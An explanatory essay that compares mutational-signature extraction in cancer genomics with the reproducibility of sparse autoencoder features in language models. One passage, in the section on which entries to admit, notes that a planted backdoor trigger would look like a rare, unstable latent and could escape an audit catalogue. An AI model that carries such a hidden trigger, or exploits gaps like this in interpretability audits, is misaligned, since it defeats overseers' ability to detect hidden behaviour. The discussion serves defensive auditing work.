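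Jin, Gulhan and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and sensitive mutational signature analysis with MuSiCal*, explain the problem geometrically. Each tumour is a point in a space with one axis per channel. Exposures cannot be negative, so every tumour lies inside the cone of points that one can reach by adding up the signatures in various amounts. Any cone that encloses the tumours, and has no negative coordinates itself, fits the data equally well. There are usually infinitely many. In matrix terms, for any invertible matrix Q,

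W H = (W Q)(Q⁻¹ H)

and the new pair of tables is as good as the old one if neither contains a negative entry. In the toy example, Q has 0.75 on its diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. An NMF program starts from random values and settles on one of the possible solutions, so separate runs can end in different places.

How far a signature can drift depends on its shape. A typical distortion is to subtract a little of one signature from another, but this is limited because entries can't be negative. If a signature is zero in a channel where the signature being subtracted is high, nothing can be subtracted. A flat signature has some weight in every channel, so it can lose a lot before any channel reaches zero.

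Jin and colleagues simulated tumours from four real signatures, SBS3, SBS8, SBS12 and SBS23. Standard NMF recovered the last three accurately. SBS3 is flatter than the others, and the recovered version had too little weight in the channels where the other three are high. When they expressed this distorted profile as a mixture of COSMIC signatures, the mixture included SBS39, which was not in the simulation. With real tumours, the same error could lead a researcher to report a new signature or a process that was never active. Mistakes about SBS3 can also affect treatment, because SBS3 is a sign of faulty DNA repair, which makes a tumour a candidate for drugs called PARP inhibitors.

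### Choosing the tightest cone

MuSiCal, the software that Jin and colleagues built, uses minimum-volume NMF, a method from audio separation and image analysis. It minimises

D(X | W H) + λ log det(WᵀW + δI)

D measures the mismatch between the counts and their reconstruction. Standard NMF minimises only D. The second term is a penalty with weight λ, and δ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Leplat, Gillis and Ang (2019), whose algorithm MuSiCal follows, explain the choice of penalty in *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF*. For K signatures, √det(WᵀW)/K! is the volume of the solid whose corners are the signatures and the origin. Signatures that lie close together enclose a small volume, so the penalty favours the tightest cone around the tumours.

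MuSiCal uses the largest penalty weight, λ, that does not make the reconstruction significantly worse than it is with almost no penalty. It then runs the analysis from 20 random starts, discards runs with unusually large errors, groups similar signatures from the remaining runs and averages each group.

The tightest cone is the true one only if some tumours lie on its faces. Leplat and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true signatures and exposures, apart from their order and scale, under three conditions: the data contain no noise, the table's rank equals the number of signatures, and the exposures are "sufficiently scattered". For three signatures, the last condition can be drawn as a triangle, with tumours that have a single signature at the corners and tumours that lack one of the three on the sides. The area spanned by the tumours must contain the largest circle that fits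 in the triangle (there is a further technical condition). There must therefore be tumours on every side, but there don't need to be any at the corners.

With only two signatures, the triangle shrinks to a line, and the condition requires a pure tumour at each end. The toy table has no pure tumours, so minimum-volume NMF would return the profiles of the two tumours as its signatures. It would do this on every run, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the signatures are right.

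Jin and colleagues consider the scattering condition mild and think real tumours meet it. In their main simulation, a few signatures supply most of each tumour's mutations, as estimates suggest they do in real tumours. They measured cosine error, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the recovered and true signatures. Minimum-volume NMF reduced this error by 67% to 98% compared with standard NMF, depending on the tumour type, and recovery of flat signatures improved the most. Standard NMF did better on some signatures with only a few large channels, but both methods' errors on those signatures were far below 0.001.

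MuSiCal's advantage was smaller in a second simulation, which used exposures estimated from real tumours. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, MuSiCal scored 0.929 and the widely used SigProfilerExtractor scored 0.893. Part of the difference came from MuSiCal's better choice of how many signatures to extract. Real mutation counts are also noisy, and Leplat and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee can be extended to noisy data.

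### How often SAE latents return

In principle, sparsity could make an SAE's dictionary unique, as minimum volume can for an NMF factorization. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a uniqueness theorem from earlier work on sparse dictionaries. The theorem applies when every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions, no two different codes with at most k directions give the same activation, and the data cover enough combinations of directions. Under these conditions, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly must be the same, apart from order and scale. But real SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, and their training can stop at any of many local optima.

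In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

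Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

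Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict the latent's activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

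Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in SAEs that use the TopK rule, and argue that researchers should routinely report such a figure. However, many latents could still fall below the 0.7 cut-off when the average is 0.80, and the two teams trained their SAEs differently.

Two auditors whose catalogues contain similar directions could still disagree about which entries a given sentence activates. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found an average similarity of 0.81 between the matched directions of ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. Yet when two of these SAEs processed the same token, the latents active in both made up only 40% of those active in either.

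A dictionary can also reconstruct well without being reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference SAE's. But for one common type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 29% of the latents were shared with the reference under Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, up from 2% with 5 million tokens.

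### Stable latents and the space the others share

A curator needs to know how reproducible each entry is, but pairwise comparisons give one number for a whole dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured reproducibility for each entry in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 SAEs from different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

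Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable, and that the average latent reappeared in three quarters of the runs. These figures look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because Gerasimov's team compared only decoder directions. They also studied a different model, with a dictionary half the size of the one for Pythia.

Stable latents contribute more than unstable ones to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind and measured how much worse both became. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair, but removing stable latents still did much more damage. The two groups also respond to different things, with automatic descriptions mentioning substrings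 for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often concern phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

More training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. These results, for SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, show that the type of SAE matters more than the amount of training. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k.

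| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

A curator who selected SAEs for stability alone would get repeatable entries, but the most stable type of SAE also leaves the most variance in the model's activations unexplained.

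The directions of the unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the space they span is nearly the same from run to run, so these latents are not random. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space but represent it with different axes. Similarly, A and B in the toy table span exactly the same plane as A′ and B′.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 were crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the crowded features had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The experiment shows that crowding can produce unstable latents, though they acknowledge it doesn't establish that crowding produces all the unstable latents in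 real models.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of a true list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if sparse underlying features exist and occur in enough combinations, only one efficient dictionary describes them exactly. Any smaller exact dictionary would need at least twice as many active features on some inputs. A dictionary too small to hold every feature should first learn those most prevalent in its training data, so two SAEs trained on different text should share the features that are frequent in both. In their tests, pairs of SAEs trained on five different kinds of data shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. These tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the figures may not hold for the token-by-token activations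 that auditors study. Those who believe in a true list and those who doubt it disagree mainly about the less common features.

### Making runs agree

A penalty on the weights can increase agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. Among latents that had not died during training, the share common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE they examined most closely, the penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would give much the same result, but did not test this.

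Nelson and colleagues come closer to an SAE version of minimum-volume NMF. They prove that two runs will learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if reconstruction is good, directions that are active together are nearly perpendicular, and the combinations of active latents are varied enough. The last condition has a similar role to scattered exposures in NMF. They added a more powerful encoder and a penalty that pushes directions apart when they are active together. On the simpler of their two artificial datasets, the active latents matched almost perfectly between runs, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia 160M, the same design improved reconstruction, but its overlap was 0.375, slightly below the 0.398 of ordinary TopK SAEs. A version without the new encoder reached 0.526, and allowing negative strengths without the penalty gave a higher overlap of 0.631. No SAE method has yet matched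 on real language models what minimum-volume NMF achieved in simulated tumours.

The other approach is to accept that runs differ and combine them, as MuSiCal does with its 20 starts. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and performed competitively on standard interpretability tests. A curator could compile a catalogue in much the same way, but would need several training runs per model.

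### What to admit

The simplest policy would be to admit only entries that recur across seeds. This would keep most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction, and exclude some entries that only appear meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply. Many latents still received descriptions that scored well, so a curator who relied on descriptions alone could have admitted them.

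The policy would also tend to exclude what an auditor is looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, reports that frequent and clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially between seeds. A planted trigger, such as an odd string that switches on hidden behavior, would be rare and tied to particular characters, much like the typical unstable latent. The small average effect of unstable latents doesn't show that they are safe to exclude, because a trigger that almost never appears in the test text barely affects the average. Adding runs helps only slowly. If each run has a 5% chance of learning a feature, the chance that it appears at least twice in 20 runs is only about 26%.

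Listing subspaces would preserve the region where these latents lie but lose their separate meanings. In the toy table, someone who knew only the plane could tell that the two processes together caused 150 mutations in tumour 1, but not whether the split was 100 and 50 or 125 and 25. In the same way, an auditor might see activity in a listed region without knowing what it represented or which direction to strengthen in an experiment. The regions found so far are also too large to be useful entries. In GPT-2, the unstable latents effectively occupy 59% to 65% of the dimensions at that layer. Someone would first have to divide that space into smaller parts that also recur.

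A third policy is to admit every entry and print its recurrence rate. COSMIC's entry for the unreplicated SBS40b is a precedent. The drawback is volume, since at the rate Paulo and Belrose found, nine SAEs for one component of a small model would contribute about 100,000 entries seen only once. A reasonable compromise would be a main list of recurring entries and a searchable archive of the rest.

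Neither list can include a feature that no run has learned. If Peng and colleagues are right that SAEs learn the most prevalent features in their training data first, an auditor who suspects a particular rare feature could train an SAE on text where it is common. This wouldn't help an auditor looking for an unknown trigger, who has no guess about which feature to target.

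## Choosing how many entries there should be

An analyst has to tell an NMF program how many signatures to extract, or give it a rule for deciding. SAE training also needs a dictionary size set in advance. The choice affects everything in the catalogue, including how well runs agree. Paulo and Belrose found that runs with larger dictionaries share fewer latents.

With too few signatures, the program merges separate processes. In the toy example, a single signature would have to blend A and B, and could not fit both tumours. With too many, the program splits one process across several signatures or fits random noise. Reconstruction error alone can't determine the right number, because adding a signature never makes the best possible fit worse. Every selection rule therefore needs another criterion that favours fewer signatures.

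Programs that extract signatures can merge many of them into a few. When Jin and colleagues simulated melanomas from 13 known signatures, SigProfilerExtractor returned only three signatures, and their own program, MuSiCal, returned nine. Most of the signatures that the two programs found were mixtures of the true ones, probably because the same processes tend to occur together in tumours.

### Weighing stability against error

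*Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* (Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that tries every number of signatures from 1 to 25 and runs NMF 100 times for each. Before each run, the tool redraws the mutation counts at random around their observed values, so a count of 75 might become 68 or 81. It then sorts the signatures from the 100 runs into clusters, each containing one signature from every run.

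A measure called the silhouette value shows how distinct the clusters are. If a is a signature's average distance to the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means that the signature reappears almost unchanged in every run, while a value near 0 means that it is about as close to another cluster as to its own. A signature's stability is the average value over its cluster.

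For whole genomes, a solution counts as stable if its signatures have an average stability above 0.80 and none falls below 0.20. The program takes the stable solution with the most signatures as its benchmark. It then works down through the smaller stable solutions, using a rank test to compare each one's errors across tumours with the benchmark's. It stops when the errors become significantly larger and selects the last solution before that.

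The table applies this rule to made-up numbers:

| Signatures | Average stability | Lowest stability | Error | p-value against 6 signatures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.30 | < 0.001 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.20 | < 0.001 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.08 | – | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.07 | – | 0.57 |

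Seven signatures fit best but are too unstable, so the program compares smaller numbers of signatures with six. Four signatures fit significantly worse than six, but five do not, so the program selects five.

Other studies have used different rules. The last column follows *Mutational signature distribution varies with DNA replication timing and strand asymmetry*, which divides each error by the largest error, adds 1 minus the stability, and picks the lowest total among solutions with a stability of at least 0.8. This also gives five. *Genomic landscape of adult testicular germ cell tumours* chose the best fit among solutions with an average stability above 0.9, which would give four here, or six if the minimum were 0.8. These minimums are conventions, and Islam and colleagues recommend lower ones for data that cover only the protein-coding part of the genome.

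SigProfilerExtractor tends to find too few signatures. Islam and colleagues tested it on simulated genomes with 30 true signatures, and it found an average of 23.5 without noise and 21.6 when noise affected 10% of mutations. But it produced only three false signatures in 20 repetitions at the higher noise level. In *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, Xue, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that it tends to miss signatures with few mutations. They suggest that this is because the rule requires agreement between resampled datasets.

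### Starting with too many and pruning

SignatureAnalyzer uses Bayesian NMF with a technique called automatic relevance determination. It starts with more signatures than it should need and gives each one a scale parameter that limits how large its values can be. Fitting shrinks the scales of unneeded signatures towards zero, and the number of signatures that remain is the number chosen. Because the search is random, Alexandrov and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the most probable solution.

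This pruning is sensitive to noise that the statistical model does not account for. In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, SignatureAnalyzer found 26 signatures without noise. With 10% noise it found 96, about 91 of them false. Many of the false signatures had most of their weight in a few channels. Islam and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own program, but *Compressive Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization for mutational signatures analysis* (2024), which proposes a third method, reports a similar weakness. When the simulated counts varied more than the model assumed, SignatureAnalyzer fitted them more closely than most other methods but was among the worst at recovering the true signatures, a typical sign of overfitting.

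Xue and colleagues designed BayesPowerNMF to prune without this weakness. It gives each signature a mean exposure μ and assumes beforehand that μ is close to a tiny number, ε = 0.001. Given the signature's current average exposure h̄ in J tumours, the expected value of μ is

J₀/(J₀ + J) × ε + J/(J₀ + J) × h̄

J₀ is 10 in their experiments. With 38 tumours, the weights are 0.21 and 0.79, so an average exposure of 1,000 mutations gives a μ of about 790. A signature keeps its high exposures if many mutations would go unexplained without it. If a signature is redundant, its exposures shrink as μ falls, which lowers μ further, until both are negligible.

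The second change is to give the data less influence. Ordinary Bayesian analysis multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which measures how well a solution explains the counts. BayesPowerNMF first raises the likelihood to a power ξ between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ likelihoodᶻ × prior, with z = ξ

Suppose an extra signature raises the log-likelihood by 30 but lowers the log-prior by 20. The method keeps the signature when ξ = 1 but drops it when ξ = 0.5, because the improvement then counts for only 15. A lower ξ therefore keeps the method from adding signatures to fit small mismatches between the model and reality.

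To choose ξ, Xue and colleagues simulate tumours from older COSMIC signatures that roughly fit the real data. One simulated dataset follows the model exactly. The other three contain 2% contamination, slightly altered signatures, or counts with twice the expected variance. They then choose the largest ξ at which the method recovers the known signatures well in all four datasets without adding spurious ones. An existing catalogue therefore affects how many new entries the next analysis will find.

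In simulated liver cancers with 21 true signatures, BayesPowerNMF found an average of nine from 30 tumours, while SigProfilerExtractor needed 230 tumours to find as many. BayesPowerNMF produced a spurious signature in only one of 15 full simulated datasets. From 326 real liver cancers, it extracted 25 signatures and SigProfilerExtractor extracted 14. Nine of BayesPowerNMF's signatures and three of SigProfilerExtractor's best matched COSMIC signatures that earlier work had not linked to liver cancer. Some of these may be discoveries and others mistakes, and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish them, so the results on real tumours are harder to judge. BayesPowerNMF also performs worse than ordinary Bayesian analysis when the model is exactly right.

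### The 2020 comparison

Alexandrov and colleagues applied an earlier version of SigProfiler and SignatureAnalyzer to the same cancers. In that version of SigProfiler, a person chose the number of signatures after looking at the stability and error of each solution. They first tested both programs on 11 simulated datasets with 64,400 samples in total. Both recovered the known signatures well, and when they extracted a wrong signature, it was usually because the right number was difficult to choose.

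On the real whole genomes, the two programs nearly agreed about tumours with few mutations and disagreed widely about hypermutated ones:

| Tumours | Share of tumours | Share of mutations | SigProfiler | SignatureAnalyzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few mutations | 94.4% | 47% | 31 signatures | 35 signatures |
| Hypermutated | 5.6% | 53% | 13 more | 25 more |

The selection rules explain only part of the gap. SignatureAnalyzer used 1,536 substitution channels, while SigProfiler's reference analysis used the usual 96, and finer channels can reveal additional distinctions. SignatureAnalyzer also used more signatures to explain each tumour, and the two programs produced different profiles and exposures for flat signatures.

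Alexandrov and colleagues concluded that choosing the number of signatures is "rarely amenable to complete automation". They also considered signatures from laboratory experiments, the literature on DNA damage and repair, and whether different groupings of tumours gave consistent results. They presented SigProfiler's signatures as the main set, partly for continuity with the previous COSMIC version. The size of the standard catalogue therefore depends partly on expert judgement and convention.

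Which tumours are analysed together can matter more than how many signatures are extracted. *Identification and Validation of a Previously Missed Mutational Signature in Colorectal Cancer* describes SBS_D, one of 16 signatures extracted from 802 colorectal cancers with working DNA repair. It accounts for 8.5% of the mutations in those cancers. When the researchers added tumours with faulty repair, bringing the total to 981, they extracted 27 signatures, but none resembled SBS_D. Extracting more signatures did not help because the added tumours had changed which signatures the program could separate.

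### When a split is real

COSMIC once listed the effects of ultraviolet light as a single signature, SBS7. With more data, Alexandrov and colleagues divided it into four:

| Signature | Main mutations | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SBS7a | C>T after a T | One type of ultraviolet damage |
| SBS7b | C>T after a C | Another type of ultraviolet damage |
| SBS7c | T>A before a T | Cell inserts T opposite a damaged T |
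| SBS7d | T>C before a T | Cell inserts G opposite a damaged T |

Alexandrov and colleagues say only that SBS7a and SBS7b "may" correspond to different products of ultraviolet damage. The chemistry makes this plausible. *Mechanisms of UV-induced mutations and skin cancer* describes two main kinds of damage from ultraviolet B light, cyclobutane pyrimidine dimers and (6–4) photoproducts, both of which join neighbouring pyrimidines.

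Chemistry alone would not have produced the split, because if every tumour had the four patterns in the same ratio, a single merged signature would fit exactly as well. Alexandrov and colleagues infer that one exposure starts several processes whose activities are closely but not perfectly correlated, and NMF can use the small differences to separate them. The evidence is weaker for some of the four than for others. Xue and colleagues found that the profile of SBS7d was highly uncertain in real melanomas, and some of the extra melanoma signatures from SigProfilerExtractor looked like near-duplicates.

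The split of SBS17 is more doubtful. Alexandrov and colleagues separated it into SBS17a, which is mostly T>C, and SBS17b, which is mostly T>G. But *5-Fluorouracil treatment induces characteristic T>G mutations in human cancer* reports that the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil produced both kinds of mutation in a laboratory experiment, and that the resulting pattern had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the undivided signature. The paper found no evidence of two independent processes. A follow-up, *Common anti-cancer therapies induce somatic mutations in stem cells of healthy tissue*, therefore recombined the two signatures to measure the drug's effect.

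One drug causing both SBS17a and SBS17b doesn't prove that the split is wrong, since ultraviolet light causes all four parts of SBS7. It would help to know whether the ratio of SBS17a to SBS17b varies reliably between tumours. *Cancer evolution and multi-omic profile of relapsed colorectal liver metastases after treatment* reports SBS17b in two patients who had received 5-fluorouracil, and SBS17a in only one of them. The two may therefore vary separately, but two patients are too few to settle it, and a program can easily misassign a small number of mutations. Also, no proposed mechanism clearly distinguishes SBS17a from SBS17b.

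Curators of model features could apply similar tests. Two latents should have separate entries if their activity varies separately across texts and if strengthening them has different effects on the model. Testing effects is easier for features than for signatures, because an experimenter can do it directly on the model.

### What happens as a dictionary grows

SAE builders usually choose the number of latents to suit their computing budget. Many of the dictionaries discussed so far have 16,384, 32,768 or 65,536 latents. These sizes are powers of two, which are convenient for computing, rather than estimates of how many features a model has.

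The choice matters because a general latent in a small dictionary can split into several specific ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. Earlier work at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined whether any one SAE width is the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. Every doubling reduced reconstruction error, though the reduction shrank from 18% at the first doubling to 6% at the last.

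Leask and colleagues studied the extra latents by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If an added latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already covered the same information, which is now counted twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

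Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used cosine similarity instead. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The second-smallest SAE had 1,536 latents, of which 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on text where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

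Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller dictionaries' errors therefore came partly from missing features, not only from describing known features too coarsely. However, the similarity threshold is a rough guide, and they had to lower it to 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

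### Why wider does not always mean finer

In genomics, extracting more signatures normally gives narrower ones. Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger SAEs instead resembled several latents in the smaller one and seemed to combine them. They give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with only one.

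The sparsity penalty is lower for the second solution. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each with strength 1, the penalty from the earlier loss formula is 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. With enough latents available, training can therefore produce nine compound latents instead of six simple ones.

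Leask and colleagues looked for latents that combine several concepts by using a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. They used 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild the directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, with about four meta-latents for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E.

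They also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, which is more telling. When they replaced the meta-latents with their closest counterparts from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse.

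This is good evidence that many latents have simpler parts, but it is less clear that the parts can replace them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining variance may distinguish the Einstein latent from those for other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck. The meta-SAE also has its own width and sparsity penalty, so its units could be compounds too.

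Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results are compatible with the theory of Peng and colleagues that a true list exists, because rare features could keep lowering the error at every width tested. But even if there is a true list, a curator can't tell from the error curve when an SAE has reached it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

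### Nested dictionaries

A shared catalogue has many users with different tasks, so it would be awkward to choose one width for all of them. Publishing several separate dictionaries would leave users to work out how the entries correspond. A nested dictionary, often called a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian dolls, puts several widths into one numbered list. Training requires the first latents to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones:

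loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐ⁾‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and m might take the values 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. In the example of colours and shapes, a first level with six latents cannot give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so it does better to learn the three colours and three shapes. Later levels can add "blue square" if it is useful.

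In a catalogue, this would keep general entries alongside specific ones. Curators could link "blue square" to "blue" and "square", much as the label SBS7a shows its relation to SBS7. An auditor could start with the general entries and check the specific ones only where something seemed wrong.

Nesting still leaves an arbitrary choice, because someone has to set the size of each level. It also adds a constraint, so the full dictionary cannot reconstruct better than the best unconstrained one of the same size and sparsity. Some indirect evidence suggests that the loss in reconstruction quality can be small. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, HierarchicalTopK, which nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size, explained almost as much variance as ordinary TopK, and more of its latents were stable. Nesting the dictionary size may not have the same effect.

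### Applying the genomic rules to SAEs

Stability selection would work on SAEs in principle. Wider dictionaries have lower error but vary more between runs, the same trade-off as in the table of made-up numbers. A curator could train several SAEs at each width and choose the largest width at which the dictionaries are stable enough.

Choosing the number of entries this way would take a lot of computation. SigProfilerExtractor runs 2,500 factorizations by default, 100 for each of 25 candidate numbers. Training 100 SAEs at each of Leask's eight widths would mean training 800 for one layer of one model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs for GPT-2, so a smaller version is feasible, at least for small models.

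A bigger problem is that SigProfilerExtractor accepts or rejects a whole solution, and one signature with a stability below 0.20 is enough to reject it. Some latents in Gerasimov's TopK SAEs almost never reappeared, so a similarly strict rule would reject the entire dictionary, including the half that was stable. Lower thresholds would still favour narrow dictionaries, which Leask and colleagues showed to be incomplete. For an audit, it makes more sense to use a wide dictionary and test each entry's stability.

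Pruning has a rough counterpart in SAEs, where some latents stop firing during training. But how many stay live depends heavily on the settings. The weight penalty that Jedryszek and Crook tested removed about 90% of the live latents in one SAE, and nothing suggests that the model had so few features.

The calibration step in BayesPowerNMF looks more promising. A curator could build artificial activations from known directions, add realistic imperfections, and choose the SAE settings that recover those directions and no others. Xue and colleagues started from 30 COSMIC signatures that researchers already trusted. No comparable set exists for features, so the first tests would have to use invented features, and the result would depend on how closely they resembled those of a real model.

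Expert review transfers less well than any other part of the genomic method. Alexandrov and colleagues could examine 67 substitution signatures individually. At ten minutes per entry, reviewing a dictionary of 32,768 latents would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and a curator comparing several widths would have to repeat much of it. Language models can do a first pass, but few of the automated labels that Ognev and colleagues tested were clear. Human reviewers could compare the dictionaries by checking a random sample of entries at each width, then examine each entry on which an audit finding depends.

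## Entries that leak into one another

A program can report a real, well-described entry in samples that don't contain it. In genomics, this happens during extraction and during refitting.

When a program extracts signatures from many tumours together, it may assign a little of a signature to tumours that don't contain it, especially if it resembles a signature they do contain. This error is called signature bleeding. *A practical guide for mutational signature analysis in hematological malignancies* (Maura, Degasperi and colleagues, 2019) explains that it happens because extraction programs are built on the assumption that all the tumours have a similar mix of processes.

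Over-assignment happens in refitting, even with a single tumour. Each entry gives the program another way to reduce the error, so without some restriction it tends to use far too many. Maura and colleagues use "bleeding" for both faults, but they need different remedies. Extracting from a more uniform set of tumours should reduce the other fault, but it doesn't stop a refitting program from using too many entries.

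### How a false signature improves the fit

Signatures A and B from the earlier toy example should cause 100 and 50 mutations in a tumour. The expected counts are 75, 15, 20 and 40, but mutations occur at random, so the laboratory might observe 72, 18, 22 and 38. The catalogue also contains a flat signature, F, with 0.25 in every channel. Its process was never active in this tumour.

| | Observed | Best fit with A and B | Best fit with A, B and F |
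|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 72 | 72.7 | 63 + 4 + 5 = 72 |
| Channel 2 | 18 | 14.6 | 9 + 4 + 5 = 18 |
| Channel 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 |
| Channel 4 | 38 | 39.3 | 9 + 24 + 5 = 38 |
| Exposures | | A 97, B 49 | A 90, B 40, F 20 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 19.6 | 0 |

Adding the false signature reduces the error to zero, and the fit assigns it 20 of the 150 mutations. It fits because channels 2 and 3 happened to have slightly more mutations than expected. Flat signatures are especially likely to be added falsely because they can account for small surpluses in any channel. With 96 channels, the error would usually shrink but not reach zero.

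### The repair defect that myeloma did not have

This error could affect patients, for example those with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. An earlier study used the refitting program deconstructSigs with its default settings and reported possible activity of SBS3, the sign of faulty DNA repair, in a significant fraction of myelomas. SBS3 is relatively flat, like F. Doctors who trusted the result might have considered PARP inhibitors for patients unlikely to benefit.

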